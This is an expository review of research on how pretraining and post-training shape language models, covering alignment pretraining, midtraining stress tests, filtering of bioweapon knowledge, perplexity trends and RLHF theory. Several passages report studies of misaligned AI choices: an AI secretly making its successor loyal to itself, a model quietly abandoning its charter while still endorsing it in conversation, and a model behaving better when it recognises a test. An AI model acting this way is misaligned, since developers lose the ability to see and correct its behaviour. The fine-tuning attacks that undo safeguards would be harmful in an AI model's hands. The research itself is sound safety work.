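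The success of model families with long pretraining suggests that this problem is limited in practice. Under the same SFT, Llama 2 7B did clearly better than LLaMA 7B, which was trained on half as many tokens. OLMo-1B began to get worse after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or more than 2,000 per parameter. StableLM 2 1.6B and Llama 3 8B were trained on somewhat fewer tokens per parameter, but Qwen3 8B was trained on about 4,500 per parameter and still tunes well. Springer and colleagues themselves found no decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models up to 3 trillion tokens.

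This evidence does not rule out that the long-trained models would have been even better with less pretraining. Only earlier checkpoints from the same run could settle that, and Meta has not released any for Llama 3. Better data in newer models could also hide a drop in performance of a few percent caused by longer pretraining.

Springer and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, SFT on mathematics lowered scores on six other tests by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning may therefore degrade a long-trained model less than SFT does.

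Overtraining is probably a minor concern for the largest models, since developers train them on far fewer tokens per parameter. It is a greater risk for small models trained for a long time.

### Good and bad AI behaviour in the training text

Pretraining can also affect how an assistant behaves. An early experiment, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak and colleagues, 2023), used models with 124 million parameters. Its most successful method used an automatic scorer to mark passages of the training text as good or bad. The model learned from both kinds, and the researchers then prompted it with the "good" marker. This produced less undesirable text, such as insults, than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback.

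*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also pick up behaviour from what people write about AI. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model trained on them might predict that an AI assistant will do the same, and behave that way when acting as one.

The team pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. All four models then went through the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO, on 270,000 pairs of answers.

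The test had 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users wanted. For example, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The synthetic documents covered the situations drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks. The tuned models also had an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

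| Pretraining text | Articles, before tuning | Articles, after | Textbooks, before tuning | Textbooks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 33.5 | 39.6 | 31.3 |
| Little discussion of AI | 30.9 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 23.1 |
| Extra bad behaviour | 50.8 | 20.9 | 40.1 | 14.5 |
| Extra good behaviour | 9.2 | 9.3 | 5.9 | 7.1 |

The model with extra examples of good behaviour started 36 points below the ordinary one on the article questions, and tuning narrowed the gap to 24 points. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the tuned models differed by 22 points. The results on the textbook questions show that the model had not simply memorised the right choice for each situation.

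The model pretrained on extra examples of bad behaviour was the worst of the four before tuning but did better than the ordinary model afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to suppress through tuning. Touvron and colleagues made a similar observation about toxic text in Llama 2's pretraining data. Timing seems to matter, because when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only in mid-training or just after it, the tuned models chose misaligned actions about 42 percent of the time, more often than the ordinary model.

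Adding examples of good behaviour only in a final stage of 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic, reduced misaligned choices after tuning to 9.4 percent, almost the same as adding them throughout pretraining. This would be much cheaper for a developer, who could apply it to an existing base model. However, average scores on seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 points. Old novels rewritten to include a friendly AI companion were much less effective than documents about specific high-stakes situations.

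These differences are large, but the test is far from real use because the models only chose between two written actions and never had to carry one out. Tice and colleagues pretrained each version only once, so some of the stranger results could be due to chance. Their safety examples for SFT and DPO dealt mostly with harmful requests from users, not with deception or power-seeking by the AI, which gave the pretraining an advantage.

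Other models did as well without the special documents. Ai2's tuned OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned action on 7.7 percent of the article questions, fewer than the model with extra examples of good behaviour. OLMo 2 differed in both pretraining and tuning, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that a developer can reach a low score on this test in other ways.

### Whether the effects last at larger scale

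In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found a reason to add such text early, although most developers would prefer to add it late so that they can try several versions without repeating all of pretraining. They had a language model write short comments on about 10 percent of the training documents, from the point of view of an assistant with a fixed set of values. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only in mid-training. All versions then went through identical SFT.

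The early comments led to better choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. This advantage grew with scale, from about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens to 19 points for one with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. But comments in mid-training worked at least as well as comments from the start at making models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

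Tice and colleagues had found much less benefit from starting early, perhaps because their documents closely matched many of the test questions. Minder and colleagues' result also depended on the tuning. Their SFT examples had the same assistant voice as the comments, and the benefits shrank when they used ordinary answers instead. The trend comes from only two models, which differed in both size and training length, so it would be rash to extend it to frontier scale.

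The closest evidence on larger models is discouraging. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) mid-trained base models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about an invented shipping company, whose AI dispatchers either followed a charter of rules or maximised profit. The models then learned the dispatcher's job from 8,192 SFT examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the two motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90 percent of the time if it had been trained on the charter documents, and chose the profitable option 92 percent of the time if it had been trained on the profit documents.

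Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The model trained on the charter now followed it only 13 percent of the time. In ordinary conversation, it still explained and endorsed the charter as well as before, so a developer who only talked to the model would probably have missed the change.

The mid-training also generalised weakly to rules that the SFT examples left out. For two such rules, it raised the largest model's compliance rate from 19 to 53 percent. The gain was smaller when the documents only described these two rules and did not demonstrate them. In a 26-billion-parameter model, mid-training on the charter raised compliance with it by 34 points after SFT but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

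Behaviour learned in pretraining may still last in other settings. Baines and colleagues used an artificial task and much less special text than Tice and colleagues did, and they added it only in mid-training. They also cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's work on its Claude models, among evidence that some effects survive later SFT and reinforcement learning. Frontier models, however, go through much longer and more varied tuning than any model in these experiments. Some influence from pretraining seems likely at that scale, but developers can't count on it to outweigh conflicting tuning examples.

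### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Tuning may change a model's behaviour more easily than it teaches the model facts it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with 6.9-billion-parameter models that had the same design as Pythia. They pretrained each model on 550 billion tokens, using ordinary text for one and text without documents related to biological weapons for the others.

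A program first searched every document for terms from a list. The strictest version of the filter removed any document with at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the total. In a more selective version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the last stage of pretraining and restored the harmless ones. This filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing for the whole training run.

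O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the original test right, so the team removed items that other models could answer without reading the question. They also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated tests did not fall.

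The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of papers on these subjects. The filtered models' scores stayed well below the ordinary model's for 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added by tuning usually fail within a few hundred. The team also tested circuit breaking, a tuning method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

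This is one of the clearest cases of pretraining limiting what later tuning can do. But the protection has limits. The largest attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and an attacker with good data could easily continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think the data would be harder to get than the computing time, noting that WMDP's developers spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests.

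Filtering also doesn't help when someone gives the model the missing information. The filtered models could answer questions about a biology paper when its abstract was in the prompt, so an assistant with web search might look up what was filtered out of its training data. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

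Removing undesirable text from pretraining data works less well against bad behaviour than against dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined another group's models, which were pretrained on data with little toxic or harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. A specific scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, whereas a model can learn to be rude or to comply with a harmful request from almost anywhere in the data. Tice and colleagues similarly found that adding examples of good AI behaviour helped much more than removing discussion of AI.

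It is uncertain how well filtering would work at frontier scale. O'Brien and colleagues tested base models that had no instruction tuning and were less capable than other open models of their size. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the rest of biology, or learn them from the few documents a filter misses. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of gpt-oss-120b but published no unfiltered version for comparison, so its attempt to tune the model for biology can't show how much the filter helped.

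## Statistical comparisons across many released models

Evidence on the largest models must come mainly from what companies release or disclose. In November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out text. The values were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that has solved open mathematical problems.

These small differences in log-perplexity add up over a long text. A model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 40 percent at a log-perplexity of 0.91 and about 47 percent at 0.76. These probabilities multiply across tokens, so the newer model would give the actual text a probability about three million times higher over 100 tokens.

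Most of the fall in perplexity since GPT-4 came in 2026. Perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was a far better assistant. From this, thezvi (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from tuning and the move to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, which had a larger base model. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

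The evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to the record. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. The steeper line covers less than a year and only a few models, so the ratio is uncertain. METR's range is about 4 to 10 times, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

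### Doubts about OpenAI's record

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a different tokenizer from GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for the change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it should need fewer tokens for the same code. If it needs 10 percent fewer, a model with a log-perplexity of 0.904 per new token would have about 0.81 per old token, well below GPT-4's 0.91. Without a correction, pretraining could have improved after GPT-4 even though the figures stay flat. The tokenizer change wouldn't affect the comparison between GPT-4o and later models that share its tokenizer.

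The test text is also narrow, since it is only a small amount of code from OpenAI's codebase. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, because newer models train on more code and so may have improved faster on this text than on other kinds. thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 546 domains of text because a single score on one body of text hides how differently models do on its parts.

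Some researchers train their own models instead of comparing released ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the best public model designs and training corpora from each year between 2019 and 2025. Since their models had learned from different text, they compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of the loss on a fixed dataset. They found that better data had reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while better designs and training methods had reduced it 3.7-fold. Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, about a two-thousandth of what Pythia-12B took, so the relative size of the two gains could be quite different for large models.

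The reason OpenAI's curve bends is also disputed. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and could apply two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall is partly catching up and may not last. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat but doesn't claim to be certain of it.

Anthropic's figures lend this some support. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki on December 4 by reporting the loss of Anthropic's base models. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and then to 0.225 for an internal model in November. By a rough calculation from those three points, it fell about twice as fast after April as before, a much milder acceleration than OpenAI's.

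### Similar base models, different assistants

Kaplan also compared loss with the finished model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The table gives the figures that 凤凰网 took from his charts. The two companies measure loss on different text and in different units, so losses can be compared only within a company.

| Model | Base model's loss | Finished model's capability score |
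|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, which had a clearly better base but no reasoning training, scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. For OpenAI in that period, reasoning training on an old base raised scores about twice as much as a better base with conventional tuning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with equal losses also differ in score by more than 10 points.

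Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. That fits the table, though "tuning" here has to include longer thinking. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computing per answer and written reasoning within the same few months, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects using released scores.

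In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of comments begun in 2024, the blogger points out that the ECI scores of OpenAI's best models began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and those of Anthropic's best models did so only in late 2025. Large-scale reasoning training may have given both companies the same one-time boost, a year apart. But Anthropic's pretraining also improved faster around the time its scores sped up, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from tuning.

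A worse loss doesn't always mean a worse base model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to real text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. More realistic causes include an unusual tokenizer or a training objective other than predicting the next token. Kaplan adds that the way a developer lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining can change the loss without changing how well the model does after reinforcement learning. These differences matter a good deal when comparing model families, but little when comparing successive models from one company with a stable recipe.

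Kaplan's article also reports that Anthropic tuned four Claude models of increasing size and strength together, then scored each for misaligned behaviour in automated audits, where lower is better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. This is a rare comparison of frontier models that differ mainly in their base model, and it suggests that a stronger base model learns more from alignment training. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise a test, so its lower score may partly reflect better behaviour when it thinks it is being tested.

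### Ivanov's regression

A handful of models from two companies can't show how much of recent progress came from better base models in general. In November 2026, Ivanov tried to estimate this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using open-weight models because anyone can measure their base models directly.

He took every reasoning model that had an ECI score and an available base version, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine. That left 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the log-perplexity of each base model on nine datasets: three of web text, three of code and three of other material. All the text was newer than any of the models' training data, so no model could have memorised it. He also adjusted the results so they didn't depend on the tokenizer.

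He then fitted a linear formula to the 19 models:

capability score = a + b × (base log-perplexity) + c × (release date of the tuned model)

The coefficient b measures how much the score changes with a better base model among models released at the same time, and c measures how much the score rises per year among models whose bases predict text equally well. The formula explained 90 percent of the variation in scores, and c was 6.9 points a year (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0).

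Using Epoch AI's method, Ivanov found that the best open-weight reasoning models had been gaining 13.3 points a year. Among open models, capability at a fixed base log-perplexity rose 6.9 points a year, or 52 percent as fast, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent.

Log-perplexities on code, web text and the other material were strongly correlated, and each gave about the same estimate. This also weakens Ord's objection to OpenAI's record, although OpenAI's test set is much smaller and its models may have shifted towards code more than the open ones did. When Ivanov restricted the data to a single developer, the estimate changed more, but its error bars still included 52 percent.

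### What the 52 percent includes

The coefficient c covers everything that improved over time and didn't show in the base model's log-perplexity. Better tuning is probably the largest part, but longer reasoning at the time of use counts too. The 52 percent of progress attributed to c therefore includes more than tuning, so the 52/48 split isn't simply between tuning and pretraining.

Some of it may even come from pretraining. The Llama copies in *OctoThinker* scored nearly the same before reinforcement learning and very differently afterwards, because they had been trained on different text in mid-training. If developers have become better at choosing such text, and the improvement barely affects how well a model predicts ordinary web pages, it will appear in Ivanov's formula as an effect of release date. More generally, newer models tend to have better bases, so any part of a base's quality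 that log-perplexity doesn't capture will tend to inflate c. The 52 percent figure would then overestimate tuning's share.

The estimate could also be too low. Strong base models are usually tuned well too, and among models released at the same time, the formula counts the gains from both as gains from the base model.

Another assumption is that a year of progress adds the same number of points to any base model's score. The reinforcement learning experiments suggest otherwise, since some bases gained a lot and others almost nothing. If tuning works better on better bases, part of the gain depends on the base and the tuning together, and no percentage split between them is strictly correct. Nineteen models are too few to test whether it does.

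The sample also begins after the shift from ordinary chat models to reasoning models, so it leaves out the effect of that shift. In Kaplan's figures, the step from GPT-4o to o1 added 15.5 points, more than two years of progress at Ivanov's rate of 6.9 points a year. A regression that started in 2024 might well have attributed a larger share to tuning.

Ivanov isn't sure that his result applies to closed models, particularly if log-perplexity reached a limit and models could improve only through tuning and longer reasoning. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that current base models are already good enough for tuning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, but this forecast goes well beyond the range of Ivanov's data. Within that range, the regression is reasonable evidence that neither better base models nor better tuning alone accounts for nearly all of the recent progress in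 open models.

### Observational scaling laws

Ivanov's method resembles an earlier one from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). Researchers studying how performance grows with compute usually train a series of models themselves, as DeepMind did for Chinchilla. Ruan and colleagues instead used about a hundred models that others had already released.

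They first looked for patterns in the models' scores on standard tests such as MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval. A model that did well on one test usually did well on the others, and three combined scores captured about 97 percent of the variation. The most important of the three alone captured about 80 percent and works roughly as a measure of general ability. Within each family, ability S rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

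S = θ log C + ν

The slope θ and the starting level ν differ from family to family, so two families can use the same compute and produce base models of different ability. A developer that knows its own θ and ν can still predict fairly well how a larger model will perform. Ruan and colleagues also used the ability scores of weaker models to predict how GPT-4 would perform as an agent, and how much step-by-step reasoning prompts would help stronger models. A base model's position on these few scales thus predicted a good deal about how well it could later be made to perform.

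Compute alone is a much poorer guide across families, and it has become even less reliable. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Faisal. That is less than about 2.6 times the total for Llama 3.1 405B, a far weaker model.

Within one training recipe, the relationship between training budget and test accuracy can be very regular. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) kept the number of training tokens per parameter fixed and found that a simple power law linked the training budget to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests. Many researchers had considered such scores unpredictable, because a model's choice in a multiple-choice question also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options. The fixed ratio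 matters here because the seven families differ enormously in tokens per parameter.

### Training on the test task

Newer families usually beat older ones even at equal compute, but *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) challenges the conclusion that their developers have become better at pretraining. Developers increasingly pretrain on text that resembles the common tests, such as multiple-choice questions or worked school mathematics. Unlike contamination with the actual test problems, this only gives the model practice at that kind of question. It is legitimate, but a family with more practice will look stronger than it otherwise would.

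Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared more than 50 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. At equal training compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 17 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, with a separate set for each test. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead nearly disappeared.

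On these two tests, much of the newer base models' apparent advantage therefore came from preparation that a later user could easily add. Preparation also helped explain some supposed thresholds in scale. Small models often score no better than chance on MMLU, so the ability to answer its questions seems to appear suddenly above a certain size. After the same preparation, smaller models scored above chance and scores grew more smoothly with compute.

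This result is compatible with the experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which Llama 2 7B stayed well ahead of LLaMA 7B after identical SFT. Llama 2 7B took twice as much compute to pretrain, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed the effect of compute from their comparison. Pretraining still mattered in their comparison, since models with more compute scored higher after the practice. But their result implies that the scores of untuned models are a bad way to choose between a new family and an older one of similar compute. Tuning both on a small sample of the intended task first would be a fairer test.

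The same effect could account for part of Ivanov's time trend. If newer models have been trained more on the kinds of tasks in ECI, they would score higher than older models at the same log-perplexity without an equal gain in general ability. Epoch AI found weak evidence of this. Progress on several of its measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but progress on WeirdML did not. WeirdML is a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on.

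### How well base and tuned models predict people

Comparing each base model with its own tuned version controls for differences between families. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) does this for the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families. It measures how well a model predicts what people do in psychology experiments, though developers rarely aim for this.

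The Psych-201 dataset contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants, written out as text. In one experiment, people saw words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key if the word existed in English and another if it didn't. The model receives the instructions and the person's earlier choices, and assigns a probability to each possible next choice. Its score is its log-perplexity on the choices people made.

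The base model predicted human behavior better than its tuned version in almost every pair. Binz and colleagues report the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The gap averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models tuned to handle images. By convention, even 0.2 is a small effect, so a single pair would prove little. The result is convincing because it was consistent across model families, sizes and prompt formats.

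Binz and colleagues also found that the models' top choices matched people's most common choices less often after tuning, which means tuning had changed which choices the models rated most likely. Overconfidence alone would not have done this, because it leaves a model's top choice unchanged. It could still worsen the models' predictions of individual choices, and tuning did make GPT-4 overconfident. People are inconsistent, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on one choice gets a large penalty whenever someone chooses differently.

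The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. People make systematic mistakes in reasoning, and a base model is trained on a great deal of their text. Training that rewards correct answers teaches the model to avoid those mistakes, and apparently also makes it less likely to predict them in people.

Newer Qwen base models predicted people better than older ones, but instruction tuning reduced predictive performance more with each generation, by 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Heavier tuning is the obvious explanation, though the comparison can't show which part of it is responsible. Base models are the better choice for simulating survey respondents or patients, but Alibaba no longer releases them for its largest models. The best predictor in the study was Qwen2.5-72B, released in 2024.

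Telling the model a participant's age, nationality or diagnosis, a popular way to make simulated people more realistic, changed the predictions of individual choices by at most 0.02. But Centaur, a model researchers had fine-tuned on an earlier and smaller collection of such experiments, improved by 0.28 on average on experiments it hadn't seen. Tuning can therefore make a model either more or less human-like, depending on whether it rewards predicting what people do or giving the correct answer.

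## Whether tuning adds abilities or selects among existing ones

Ivanov's regression attributes about half of the recent progress in open models to something other than the base model's log-perplexity. But a regression can't show whether tuning teaches abilities that the base model lacks or only makes the model give its best existing answers more often. If it only does the latter, the base model sets a limit that later training can't raise.

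### The best possible outcome of RLHF

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which shows what perfect training would do. For one prompt, the objective adds up over all possible answers y:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

Here π₀ is the starting model, π the tuned model, r the reward and β the strength of the KL penalty. Since r(y) equals β log exp( r(y)/β ), the two sums combine into one:

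−β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / ( π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) ) ]

The products π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) don't add up to one, but dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into probabilities:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

The objective then becomes

β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

Training can't change Z, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. The best possible model is therefore π*, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results.

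Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 90 percent, B 9.9 percent and C 0.1 percent. Only C is correct, so its reward is 1 and the others' rewards are 0. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies C's probability by about 7.4 before rescaling, and C rises to 0.7 percent. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and C rises to 96 percent. A remains about nine times as likely as B in both cases because their rewards are equal.

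The formula therefore allows drastic changes, but it assumes that the reward of every answer is known. A real algorithm learns about C only by sampling it. A batch of 64 samples has only a 6 percent chance of containing C, and a 95 percent chance requires about 3,000 samples. Until C appears, every answer scores zero and the reward provides no signal for updating the model, so training may never find the solution that the formula gives.

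The formula doesn't set an absolute limit either. A language model gives every string of tokens some probability above zero, so a small enough β can promote any of them. Many RLVR runs, including the one for Falcon-H1R, drop the KL penalty, so the main obstacle is finding good answers.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts. Training on easy problems may therefore make C more likely on a hard one before the model has ever produced C, so the formula alone isn't enough to determine what tuning adds.

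### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculated how long the search can take. They assume that each prompt has exactly one correct answer of N tokens, with k options for each token, and that the reward is 1 for this answer and 0 for any other. They also assume that training adjusts only the model's last layer, and that some setting of this layer would score every correct next token above the alternatives by at least a margin γ.

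Let α be the probability that the model writing the practice answers gives the correct one. For prompts with at least this probability, reducing the error to ε takes about

1 / (αγ²ε)

training steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving α doubles the work, which is manageable if α is one in a thousand. But a model that picks every token at random has an α of 1/kᴺ. With 32 options and 128 tokens, the values in one of their simulations, that is about one chance in 5 × 10¹⁹².

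The barrier concerns the average error over all prompts, which is about 1/(γ²n) after pretraining on n examples. In the worst case, any method that rewards only complete answers needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with N to reduce the error far below that level. A better pretraining algorithm with the same number of examples doesn't avoid the problem.

Process rewards, which check an answer after every token, avoid this problem. A model guessing at random then needs about 32 guesses per token, or roughly 4,100 for the whole answer. In the simulation, the pretrained model's chance of success was below 10⁻¹² on 4 of 32 kinds of prompt. Rewards for complete answers never improved the model on these, but process rewards did.

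This theorem describes a much simpler system than a real language model. Tuning normally changes every layer, and most mathematics problems have many acceptable solutions, which makes the search easier. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B with its base version on MATH-500 and found that both failed completely on the hardest problems. But they sampled only 64 answers per problem, which leaves a 94 percent chance of missing an answer as rare as C.

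Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the role of an output's starting probability by rewarding models for producing an exact film quotation about a box of chocolates. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced the quotation about 3.5 percent of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5 percent and never learned it. These results don't establish 0.5 percent as a general threshold, because the models differ in size and Qwen3-1.7B might have learned the quotation with a longer run or larger batches.

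When the reward gave partial credit for text close to the quotation, reinforcement learning could teach the quotation even to models that almost never produced it. But computing that reward requires already knowing the quotation, and developers rarely have such detailed guidance for a problem they want a model to solve. Bansal and colleagues' early checkpoints also fit the idea that reinforcement learning depends on what a model can already produce, since those with a higher initial pass@k generally ended higher.

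### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known statement that tuning adds little comes from *LIMA*, a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues. They tuned LLaMA-65B on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning, and got a strong assistant. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use.

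Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that a chatbot test mostly measures style. They tuned base versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral on up to 10,000 examples of particular tasks, such as school mathematics and programming. Accuracy P kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. On school mathematics, Llama 3 8B had nearly stopped making formatting mistakes after 100 examples, but its reasoning mistakes kept decreasing as the number of examples grew to the full 7,500.

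They also tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples from GSM8K's training set. The LIMA version solved 14.7 percent of the GSM8K test, and the GSM8K version solved 46.5 percent. GPT-4o nevertheless preferred the LIMA version's answers in 84 percent of comparisons and the GSM8K version's in less than 1 percent. Someone relying only on a preference test could therefore wrongly conclude that 1,000 general examples are enough.

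This is strong evidence that a handful of examples doesn't bring out everything a base model can do, but weaker evidence that tuning created the reasoning ability. Llama 3 was pretrained on plenty of mathematics, and further examples may have trained it to use the same skills more reliably.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial. They trained only the last layer of the Llama 2 base model, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, to imitate the probabilities of Llama 2-Chat. Training this layer can change which words the model prefers, but not how it processes the text before choosing them.

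| Model | GSM8K, percent correct | TruthfulQA, percent truthful and informative | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7 | 34 | 0.77 |
| 7B base with a new last layer | 14.0 | 66 | 0.00 |
| 7B chat | 23.0 | 68 | 0.00 |
| 13B base | 6.6 | 23 | 0.85 |
| 13B base with a new last layer | 22.6 | 55 | 0.00 |
| 13B chat | 32.4 | 71 | 0.00 |

The new last layer removed all the measured toxicity and gave the full improvement on a test of harmful requests. On average, it recovered 78 percent of the gain in truthfulness and 58 percent of the gain in mathematics. In one example, the modified model organized its solution like the chat model but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. Much of the effect of Meta's tuning was therefore shallow in this sense, but a substantial part of the gain in mathematics wasn't.

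Training on LIMA's thousand examples gave worse results than the new layer on every test and made models of both sizes slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests. Evidently, a dataset that small can teach a model to be helpful without teaching it when to refuse.

### A definition in kilobytes

People on both sides of this argument use "knowledge" and "ability" loosely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a quantity. The complexity of a task T at score δ is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches the score:

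C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

A second version, C(T, δ | θ), lets the program use a model's parameters θ without counting their length. The difference between the two versions is the amount of information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks need a very long program without the pretrained model but a short one with it.

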